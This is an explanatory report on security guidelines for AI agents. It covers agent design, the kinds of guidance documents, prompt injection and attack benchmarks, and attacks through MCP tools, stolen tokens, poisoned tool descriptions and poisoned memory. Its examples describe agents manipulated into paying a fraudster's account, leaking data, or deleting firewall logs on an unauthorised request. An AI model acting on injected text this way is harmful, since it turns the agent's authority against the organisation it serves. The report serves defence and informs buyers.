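# Security guidelines for AI agents: what they ask for and who writes them

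## What an AI agent is and what a security guideline can require

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions toward a goal and software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, update records and buy supplies. An agent often reads material from outside the organisation and has access to systems inside it, so an attacker who controls some of what it reads may gain influence over what it does. The agent can also cause damage by mistake, with no attacker involved. Since late 2025, security groups, industry alliances and government agencies have published documents on how to build and run agents securely. Most of these are guidelines, meaning advice that nobody has to follow unless a contract, regulator or law requires it.

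### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model can send an email or move money only through the harness, the ordinary software around it that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. The context is the text the model receives each time it runs. A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call, such as email, a database or a payment system. Memory is the notes and records that the harness stores and inserts into later contexts. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to other systems that the agent may act.

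Official definitions describe the same parts under other names. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", or harness, that equips it with tools. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, prefers the word "harness" because the engineered system, and not the model alone, delivers the capability. ASD (2026) points to security benchmarks on which a well-built harness mattered as much as the model inside it, and holds that mid-tier models in a good harness can match top-tier ones. A buyer therefore learns rather little about a product from the name of its model, because two agents with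 the same model can differ in every tool, credential and check.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, draws the boundary more narrowly. In its *AI security has to be built in the open*, a "guest harness" only requests an action, and a separate enforcement layer at the affected system allows, narrows or blocks it. If an attacker takes over the harness, they can remove a spending limit that exists only there, but a limit inside the payment system still applies.

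### One cycle of a purchasing agent

A fictional manufacturing company has a purchasing agent that reads supplier emails, looks up contracts and can issue payments of up to $10,000. The example is based on a scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that ASD (2026) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom first published on 1 May 2026. In that scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments. The manufacturer's agent has less power because it can only read contracts, not change them, and its payments have a limit.

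Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for $6,200. The harness first combines the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and its inputs, any notes from memory, and the email into one text, called the context. The model processes this text and produces a tool call, a short structured request that names the contract-lookup tool and gives the supplier's number. So far nothing has happened outside the model. The harness then checks that the tool exists and that the input has the right form, queries the contract database with the agent's credential, and adds the returned contract to the context.

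On the next pass, the context contains both the invoice and the contract. The model produces a call to the payment tool with a payee, a bank account number and the amount. The harness compares $6,200 with the ceiling, attaches the payment credential and submits the request, and the money leaves the company's account. A confirmation comes back into the context. The model may then produce another call, perhaps to email the supplier, or a closing message that ends the run.

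The company's instructions and the supplier's email both reach the model as text. The model has learned patterns for telling commands from material it should only read, but there is no fixed boundary between them. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. The credential works regardless of what led to its use, so the payment system receives a valid request from an authorised account, with no indication of which sentence in the context produced it. ASD and its partners warn that audit logs of such actions look legitimate, which delays detection.

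### What changes from a chatbot

An employee could paste the same invoice into a chatbot that only produces text. The chatbot might reply that the invoice matches the contract, and the employee would then decide whether to pay. This gives the employee a chance to catch a wrong or manipulated answer before it costs money. Nobody reviews the agent's decision before it acts unless somebody adds that step.

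In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, asked the public for information on agent security. CAISI (2026) described agents as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. The request covered only systems whose actions can create "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", as Hansen reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk. It excluded general information on chatbots and on systems that retrieve documents for a model but do not act autonomously.

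By this test, the purchasing system is an agent because it has the payment tool, and it would not be one if it could only look up contracts. The test works best when applied to all the tools together. A lookup changes nothing in the database, but it puts confidential prices into the context, and the email tool could then send them to a stranger. A chatbot becomes an agent once somebody connects it to a tool that can act, whatever the product is called.

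Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among those who answered the center that agents bring new threats, and that these threats hold back adoption. Respondents also largely agreed that basic cyber-security principles still apply but need adapting. These are opinions volunteered by interested parties, not measurements. They do fit how agents are built, since security teams already protect databases, credentials and payment systems, but a model that chooses when to use them is unfamiliar.

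### Threats, vulnerabilities and controls

A threat is a possible source of harm. For the purchasing agent, it might be a fraudster who sends false invoices, or an error in which the model turns $620.00 into $6,200. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat do harm. The payment tool is vulnerable if it accepts any bank account number the model supplies.

A control is a measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less damaging. For example, the payment system could refuse to pay any account that is not in the supplier's contract record. This would close the vulnerability, although the fraudster might look for another. The $10,000 ceiling, by contrast, does not stop a false invoice for a smaller sum but limits the loss from each one. Its exact wording matters, because twelve false invoices of $9,900 would all pass a ceiling on single payments and together cost the company $118,800.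 A ceiling of $10,000 a day would block the second such invoice on any day.

### What each kind of document obliges

Documents on agent security differ in what they require and, separately, in whether an outsider could check compliance.

A threat list names things that can go wrong. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes one for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. A company cannot strictly comply with a list of dangers. It can show only that it considered each entry, for instance with a written assessment of all ten. A taxonomy is similar but larger. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft has a new index of attacks on agents that lets readers refer to its entries precisely.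 The taxonomy itself sets no requirements, but such an index could help people who write them elsewhere.

A guideline recommends what to do about threats and leaves the decision to the reader. ASD and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to require human approval before high-impact actions. A company that lets its purchasing agent pay $9,000 invoices without human approval has arguably ignored this advice, but it has not broken a rule. NIST, NSA and CISA phrase their ten practices as commands ("Limit SI agent network access") but call all of them voluntary. Guidelines also differ in scope. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* covers agents under test and excludes those already in production, so it would not apply to the company's live payments.

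Some guidelines are much easier to audit than others. ASD and its partners recommend "robust input validation" for everything an agent takes in, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether a product has it. ASD's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026), which amends Australia's Information Security Manual, contains a control that is easier to check. The control, ISM-2138, covers permissions granted through OAuth, a common protocol that lets a user authorise one application to act on their account in another. ASD recommends that organisations review these permissions at least every six months and revoke any that are unused or excessive. An auditor can ask for the dates of the last two reviews. Precision doesn't make a guideline binding, however. ISM-2138 is worded as a recommendation, while laws that demand "reasonable" security are binding despite being vague.

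A technical specification sets out how software must behave so that products from different makers work together. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to tools and data. Such a specification matters only to developers who want their products to connect. They can test conformity automatically by sending a message in the required form and checking the reply. Passing such a test is weak evidence of security, because a request to pay a fraudster can also be in the required form.

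A standard is a specification that a recognised body has approved under a formal procedure, and that a maker, customer or independent laboratory can use to assess conformity. The related resources listed by ASD and its partners include one candidate for AI, a set of baseline security requirements from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Standards, too, are usually voluntary until a law or contract requires them.

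Much of what NIST publishes on AI security is guidance, despite the word "standards" in its name. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a planned series of "guidelines", called overlays, that adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular AI systems. Two of the five planned overlays concern agents. When NIST last updated the project's page, on 20 October 2026, it listed no draft of either.

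A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and courts or regulators can enforce it. Some government orders bind a narrower group. A US executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies, but not companies, to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Recent US documents therefore use the new terms in their titles, though they concern the same technology as before.

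The table gives the main documents on agent security in order of date. None of them is a standard or a law.

| Date | Issuer | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | OWASP | Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 | Threat list |
| 8 January 2026 | CAISI | Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for AI Agents | Request for comments |
| 1 May 2026 | ASD and five partner agencies | Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Guideline |
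| May 2026 | Riggs and colleagues, for NIST | Summary Analysis of Responses (AI 800-5) | Summary of comments |
| October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response | Guideline |
| 9 November 2026 | Hamin and co-authors, for NIST | Adversarial Machine Learning (SP 2400-102) | Draft taxonomy, open for comments until 18 December |
| 12 November 2026 | ASD | Securing AI testing environments | Guideline |
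| Undated | Open Secure AI Alliance | Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Request for comments |

### When a contract makes a voluntary list mandatory

Suppose the manufacturing company buys its purchasing agent from a vendor, and the contract obliges the vendor to "address every risk" in OWASP's Top 10. If the vendor fails to do so, the company can claim damages or perhaps end the agreement. The obligation comes entirely from the contract, and OWASP's document is still a list of threats. The contract does not bind other vendors or give regulators the power to impose fines. A supplier who loses money through the agent usually cannot enforce the contract either, because it is not a party to it.

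The contract also leaves open what counts as compliance, since "address" could mean a paragraph of analysis for each risk or a working control. To make compliance checkable, the parties have to turn the entries into specific requirements themselves. For example, a clause could require the payment system to accept only accounts in the contract record and the vendor to supply a monthly log of refusals. The parties must also choose whether the contract refers to the latest edition, which would let OWASP add to the vendor's duties without either party's signature, or to the 2026 edition, which would leave those duties unchanged even as attacks change.

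ASD and its partners suggest that vendors and operators consult the recommended design practices when sourcing agents, and they name OWASP's security project as a source for threat modelling. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's initiative on agent standards may lead to guidance that influences procurement requirements, but this forecast doesn't show that buyers already write such requirements into contracts. If enough large buyers did, vendors would struggle to sell agents that didn't meet them, and voluntary guidance would work much like regulation in that market. Guidance can also carry some legal weight without a contract, because a court may consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

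## Prompt injection: how text an agent reads can redirect it

Prompt injection works because nothing separates a model's instructions from the other material it reads. Anyone who can email an AI purchasing agent can therefore try to redirect the model that controls its payment tool. Developers have made such attacks succeed less often, but no known method of training models or filtering their input prevents them all.

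### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types text into the system that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the system leaves text in an email, web page or file that the system will later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter who has a model score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model obeys. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published his article in December 2025 and later co-wrote the six-agency guidance on agents.

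Indirect injection is usually the greater worry for agents because much of their normal work is handling material from outsiders. ASD and its partners mention phishing emails that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and web searches that bring hostile text into an agent's context.

A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, though it may use similar tricks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by attacker and target. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past limits set by the model's developer, for instance to obtain dangerous information. In a prompt injection, someone else tries to turn the system against its user. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives the purchasing agent limited protection, because the company wants it to pay invoices.

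### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases, because in both, text that should be treated as data is treated as an instruction. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to a database. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it.

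Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database then treats that text only as a value to look up or store, even if it contains a command.

David C argues that current language models have no equivalent. A model predicts each new token, a short piece of text, from all the text so far. The company's instruction to check every invoice and a supplier's sentence about a new bank account are both tokens that influence the prediction. Developers can make an attack less likely to work by marking the email as data or training the model to give it less weight, but neither creates a boundary that the software enforces. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the problem to models lacking a formal way to tell instructions from data.

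Engineers who expect a complete fix for prompt injection may build systems that are safe only if one exists. Something similar happened with SQL injection. By the time attacks peaked around 2010, SQL was a core part of many websites and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave from generative AI, and thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. His argument is based on how today's models process text, so it might not apply to a different kind of model, but companies are buying agents built on today's models.

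### The confused deputy

David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. The term comes from a story Hardy tells in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The events took place at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

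Tymshare's compiler kept statistics on its own use, so the operating system allowed it to write files in its home directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

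Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having two sets of rights, one from its home directory and one from the user who ran it, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. His remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

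A confused deputy does not have to contain a language model, and one that does can be misused without hidden text. ASD and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches on company devices. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider had no right to order it.

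Hardy's remedy only partly works for agents. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could give each the right authority. The purchasing agent's payment call is generated by a model that has processed the company's instructions and a stranger's email together. Narrower rights would limit which payments the agent can make, but the model could still be induced to use those rights on behalf of the wrong person. This is why David C thinks developers can reduce and manage the risk but not remove it.

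### A false invoice in the purchasing agent

Suppose a fraudster emails the manufacturing company in a real supplier's name. The email contains a $6,200 invoice, the fraudster's bank account number, and text meant to make the agent treat that account as approved. The agent looks up the contract as usual and finds the supplier's real account number.

The context now contains two account numbers and a passage that supports using the wrong one. If the injection fails, the model uses the number from the contract or reports the mismatch. If it succeeds, the model produces a payment call with the fraudster's number. The harness doesn't check account numbers, so the call passes its checks and the bank transfers the money.

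A human clerk might fall for the same invoice, and there is no sharp line between deceiving an agent about a fact and giving it a hidden instruction. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attack texts were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intention to override the user, which makes them hard to detect by wording alone. Restricting payments to accounts in the contract record would work however the email was phrased.

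Attackers can steal information through an agent that has no payment tool. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, let attackers use indirect injection to extract data without any action by the user (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, which confirms that the weakness existed but not that criminals used it. Still, the flaw was in a widely sold product rather than a laboratory model, and advice to avoid suspicious links would not have helped users because the attack didn't require them to click anything.

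### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can send more than one email. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, then the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. If p is 0.1%, the chance is about 10% over 100 attempts and about 63% over 1,000. A company that wants to keep the risk below 5% over 100 attempts needs a p of about 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts.

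Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who uses each failure to improve the text will do better than the formula predicts. Repeating the same text will probably do worse, because a model that ignored it once is likely to ignore it again. Defenders can also intervene. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so a log of failed tool calls may reveal it early.

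An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. Suppose every attempt works against the agent of one company in a hundred, and none works against the agents of the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts against a randomly chosen company succeeds is also only 1%. Companies that use the same model and harness may also share a weakness, so one text could work against all of them in the same week.

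Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, worked with the UK AI Security Institute to attack Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web summary of the results, reports that single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% against the older Claude Opus 4.6. The success rate for Mythos Preview was still near zero after 100 attempts. It would have reached about 10% if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, which suggests that the model resisted consistently in most scenarios.

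### Tests of defences

The AgentDojo benchmark, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became a common way to measure prompt injection. It simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. The first version combined 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger, to make 629 security cases. Ordinary code then checks whether the money moved or the email went out. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might mislead it too.

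The models of 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. The paper's introduction puts attack success against the best agents below 25%, though its closer analysis of OpenAI's GPT-4o reports rates of 46% to 48% for some versions of the attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. Results also varied greatly by setting. Attacks on the Slack tasks succeeded 92% of the time, while one demanding attack on the travel agent never succeeded.

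Adding a separate injection detector to GPT-4o lowered attack success to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Making the model choose its tools before it saw any outside text lowered attack success to 7.5%. This works well when the user's task needs only tools that read and the attacker needs one that writes. In 17% of the cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack. The same is true of the purchasing agent, which needs the payment tool to pay real invoices.

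Researchers still use the AgentDojo benchmark. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. But a low score on a fixed set of attacks has limited value, because real attackers can change their approach after seeing a defence. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore made AgentDojo extensible, and warned that stronger attacks would come.

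Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who do adapt. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. For each one, the researchers chose an automated method that repeatedly proposed an attack, observed the result and improved the attack. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The table gives the results of the automated attacks on eight defences against prompt injection.

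| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text so that the model gives it priority | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
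| Model Armor | Filters text with Google's proprietary detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2%. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

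These percentages do not measure how often a fraudster's email would succeed, because the researchers gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, let the attacking program see the detector's confidence score. A stranger who emails the manufacturing company sees neither that score nor the agent's reasoning. But if the company uses a filter that anyone can buy or download, the stranger can practise on a copy first. The results are therefore good evidence that none of these defences is enough on its own to protect a valuable target. They are weaker evidence about casual attacks, and Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

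### Results for models released in 2026

Newer models resist injection much better than the ones in those studies. OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross. The second figure matters more to the purchasing agent, and it means about 2.9% of indirect attacks got through. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 24 attempts.

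Part of the improvement may come from a change in training. Nasr and colleagues noted that training a model on a fixed collection of attacks does not protect it from new ones. In earlier work on image recognition, meaningful protection came from searching for new attacks during training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained through self-play to find weaknesses in other models, so that the company could fix them before wider release. OpenAI also observed that its latest models had "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests. Near-perfect scores on those tests therefore no longer help a buyer choose between models.

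Anthropic's results for 2026 also improved overall, though not on every test. VentureBeat reported that in one of the company's earlier system cards, which describe a model's tests, persistent attackers succeeded more than half the time. For Claude Fable 5, released in June, Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk this implies depends on whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. If each attempt independently has a 0.41% chance of success, an attacker has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. The agent is far safer if attackers succeed in only 0.41% of scenarios after all 200 attempts.

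Anthropic reported that the closely related Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injection, and criticises the company for putting this finding under a reassuring headline. Both can be right, because Anthropic's own summary placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests, so it did worse there than one of its predecessors. For Mythos 5.1, the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* records another improvement against indirect injection.

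Longer and more realistic tasks still expose weaknesses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of business workflows, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has managed. As an AI security company, it has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but even one working attack shows that a model isn't immune. A company can estimate how often attacks would succeed against its own agent only by testing that agent with its own tools and documents.

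### What guidelines ask for

ASD and its partners recommend measures at several points between the incoming email and the model. One is a clear instruction hierarchy, which ranks the parts of the context by priority. For the purchasing agent, the company's standing instructions would come first, then an employee's request, and then the contents of emails and tool results. The harness can label each part, but the ranking works only to the extent that the model has learned to follow it.

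The agencies also call for "robust" validation of everything an agent takes in. Validation works best on input with a fixed form. For example, ordinary software can check that an invoice total is a number and that the supplier exists, and discard any text the agent doesn't need. It cannot validate a supplier's explanation of a late delivery this way, because almost any sentence is valid there.

For free text, the guidance recommends prompt injection filters and an analysis of meaning to detect malicious instructions. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of genuine messages, a company that receives 20,000 genuine emails a month will lose or have to review 200 of them. Loosening the filter reduces these errors but lets more attacks through. David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

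Putting a filter in front of a resistant model helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If the filter misses 10% of attacks and the model alone would follow 1%, the combined success rate is 0.1% only if the two failures are independent. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past both the model and its filters, even when several filters were combined, because the attacker can search for text that defeats them all.

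OWASP's list for agents includes this threat as "Agent Goal Hijack". Trent (2026) proposes controls for it in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a post on his personal blog. One control is to check, before any high-impact action, that the agent's plan still fits its original task. This could catch an invoice email that makes the agent send out confidential prices. It would probably miss a false invoice in which only the account number is wrong, because paying a supplier is the agent's original task.

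The six agencies therefore claim only that strong input controls "can partially mitigate many common risks". They advise organisations to use overlapping layers of security rather than rely on any one mechanism. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He recommends that designers focus on using ordinary software to limit what the system can do after the model has read something hostile. He suggests that a task may not be a good use for a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

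## Credentials, tools, memory and other agents as routes of attack

An attacker can misuse the purchasing agent without sending it a false invoice. They can steal a credential it uses, compromise one of its tools, plant a false note in its memory or pose as another agent it works with. Some of these attacks use prompt injection, while others never involve the model. Security groups have published long lists of such threats, but they classify the same attack in quite different ways.

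### How MCP connects an agent to its tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The host, which is the application that runs the agent, connects to one or more MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools and data. Suppose the manufacturing company adds a scheduling server with a tool that books delivery slots with carriers. When the host connects, the server sends a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and required inputs, and the harness puts this list into the model's context. When the model calls the booking tool, the host passes the call to the server, which makes the booking in the carrier's system and returns the result.

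The company may be running a stranger's code, it lets the server's descriptions and results reach the model, and it often gives the server credentials for other systems. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards consortium OASIS Open, says in its white paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) that these risks depend on who wrote the server, where it runs and what it can reach. A local server typically has the same rights as the host application, so a malicious one can read the user's files. A remote server keeps its code off the company's machines but may serve many customers at once. In May 2025, a flaw in how the software company Asana separated its customers let data cross between organisations, affecting up to 1,000 of them.

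MCP's specification tells developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But CoSAI found that the protocol had no standard way to verify where a server came from, so each company has to decide for itself which servers to trust.

Checking a server before deployment also provides less assurance than it would for ordinary software. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) points out that conventional programs declare the outside code they depend on, so developers can inspect it before the program runs. Agents acquire tools and data while running, so the scheduling server could pass a review in March and send the agent a different description in June.

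MCP is changing quickly, and Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. On 28 July 2026, MCP's maintainers released its largest revision so far, which no longer requires a server to keep track of each session. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that this revision makes the developers who use the protocol, rather than the protocol itself, responsible for enforcing security.

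### Stolen tokens

A session token proves that a user has already logged in, so anyone who copies it can act as that user without a password. ASD and its partners warn that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. If a purchasing agent and a scheduling server use the same token, an attacker who breaks into the server can also make payments. The payment log may not show which program sent the request.

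An attacker caused a serious breach at Mittwald, a German web hosting company, by stealing tokens through its MCP server. The server let customers connect AI assistants to mStudio, Mittwald's platform for managing websites. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) summarises a timeline published by the company's managing director, Robert Meyer. The attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October 2026, then spent several days behaving like an ordinary customer and opening test accounts. On 27 October, they registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November and shut the server down.

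By then, the attacker had read the session tokens of customers who used the server and had compromised 56 customer projects (David, 2026, *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*). A second attack on the night of 11–12 November led Mittwald to shut down mStudio and other access again.

Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools, because some steps came only seconds apart, much faster than a person would work. This is weak evidence, since ordinary scripts are also fast. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that Mittwald offered no other evidence. It was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. Either way, the theft did not depend on a language model making a mistake, so a company could lose data this way even if its model were highly resistant to prompt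 injection.

Developers usually build MCP servers with official software kits, which have had flaws too. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw in the Python kit that let a malicious server capture credentials by redirecting the exchange in which a user grants access. On 20 October 2026, the MCP project disclosed five flaws in its TypeScript kit, one of which let servers accept tokens issued for a different service. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), installing the update does not fix three of the five unless developers also change their own code or settings. A vendor who truthfully tells the manufacturing company that it runs the latest version may therefore still be vulnerable.

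Tokens can also leak from one agent to another without a break-in. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a coding assistant with a powerful token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects. While handing over a task, the assistant passes the token to a coordinating agent that should have fewer rights. An attacker then asks the coordinating agent to make a private project public. The agent can comply because it holds the token, which makes it a "confused deputy" using authority it was not meant to have.

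### Permissions checked only once

An agent can misuse a permission that was reasonable when somebody granted it. Some systems check a component's permissions once, at startup, and reuse the result for every later request. This is faster than checking each time, but the result can be wrong by the time the system relies on it.

ASD and its partners illustrate this with a fictional agent that sorts customer support tickets. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and gives it broad access at start-up without carefully reviewing its permissions. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on the saved permissions, so it can call sensitive account functions that should need a fresh check. Because the agent is poorly separated from others, the attacker also reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

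Changing passwords would not help here, because the attacker has not stolen one. The system would have to check again, at each request, whether the component should be allowed to take that action.

### Malicious tools and look-alikes

The simplest way to get a malicious tool into an agent is to publish one and wait for somebody to install it. Attackers can give it a name close to that of a well-known tool, a practice called typosquatting. They can also publish a useful tool, wait until people trust it, and add the harmful part in an update.

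An update of this sort turned postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, into spyware in 2025. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* reports that the server had about 1,500 downloads a week. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email, including password resets, invoices and internal memos, to an outside address. The security firm Koi discovered the change. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025), a bulletin from Austria's computer emergency response team, lists Koi's report as the first sighting of a malicious MCP server in real use.

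If the purchasing agent had used postmark-mcp, each email would have reached the right supplier with the right contents. The model would have behaved correctly, and a person who read and approved every message would have seen nothing wrong, because the tool would have added the hidden copy after the model wrote the email and the person approved it.

Fake servers can do damage even earlier, when the user starts them. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro described two MCP servers on GitHub that supposedly let an AI assistant check a user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that starting either server on a Windows computer installed a program that stole data and a clipboard hijacker, which replaces a wallet address the user has copied with the attacker's. In Apiiro's test, the server fetched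 the malware about 18 seconds after launch.

Many hosts prompt the user to approve each tool call, but this attack ran without waiting for a tool call. The hijacker's wallets had taken in about $49,900 since February. The two fake servers probably brought in less than that, because the same operation had dozens of other repositories on GitHub.

### Misleading descriptions

A tool's description can also carry an attack, because the model reads it when choosing which tool to call. CoSAI calls this tool poisoning. For example, the scheduling tool's description might say that each booking must include the full supplier contract "to confirm delivery terms". The model may then copy confidential prices into a request to book a truck. The description stays in the model's context during other tasks, so it could also influence a call to the payment tool.

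CoSAI lists a related attack on the tool's schema, the formal definition of its inputs and outputs. An attacker might add a hidden input or a harmful default value. This is harder to spot than a strange sentence because the requests still reach monitoring software in the expected form.

A tool's description can mislead an agent even if it contains no instructions. ASD and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker could get an agent to book through a malicious scheduling tool instead of a legitimate one by describing the malicious tool as the fastest and most reliable.

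### Poisoned memory

Most injected text disappears from the context when a task ends, but text that gets into the agent's memory can return weeks later. Suppose a fraudster's email leads the purchasing agent to save the note "Supplier 114 has moved to a new bank account", with the fraudster's account number. A month later, the real supplier sends an invoice, the harness adds the note to the context, and the model uses the fraudster's account. A filter that inspects the invoice would not catch this, because the invoice is genuine and the false account number is in the note.

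One successful attack can therefore affect many tasks. If the agent uses the note when paying ten of the supplier's weekly $6,200 invoices before anyone notices, the company loses $62,000. Deleting the original email would not help, and staff may struggle to work out where the note came from.

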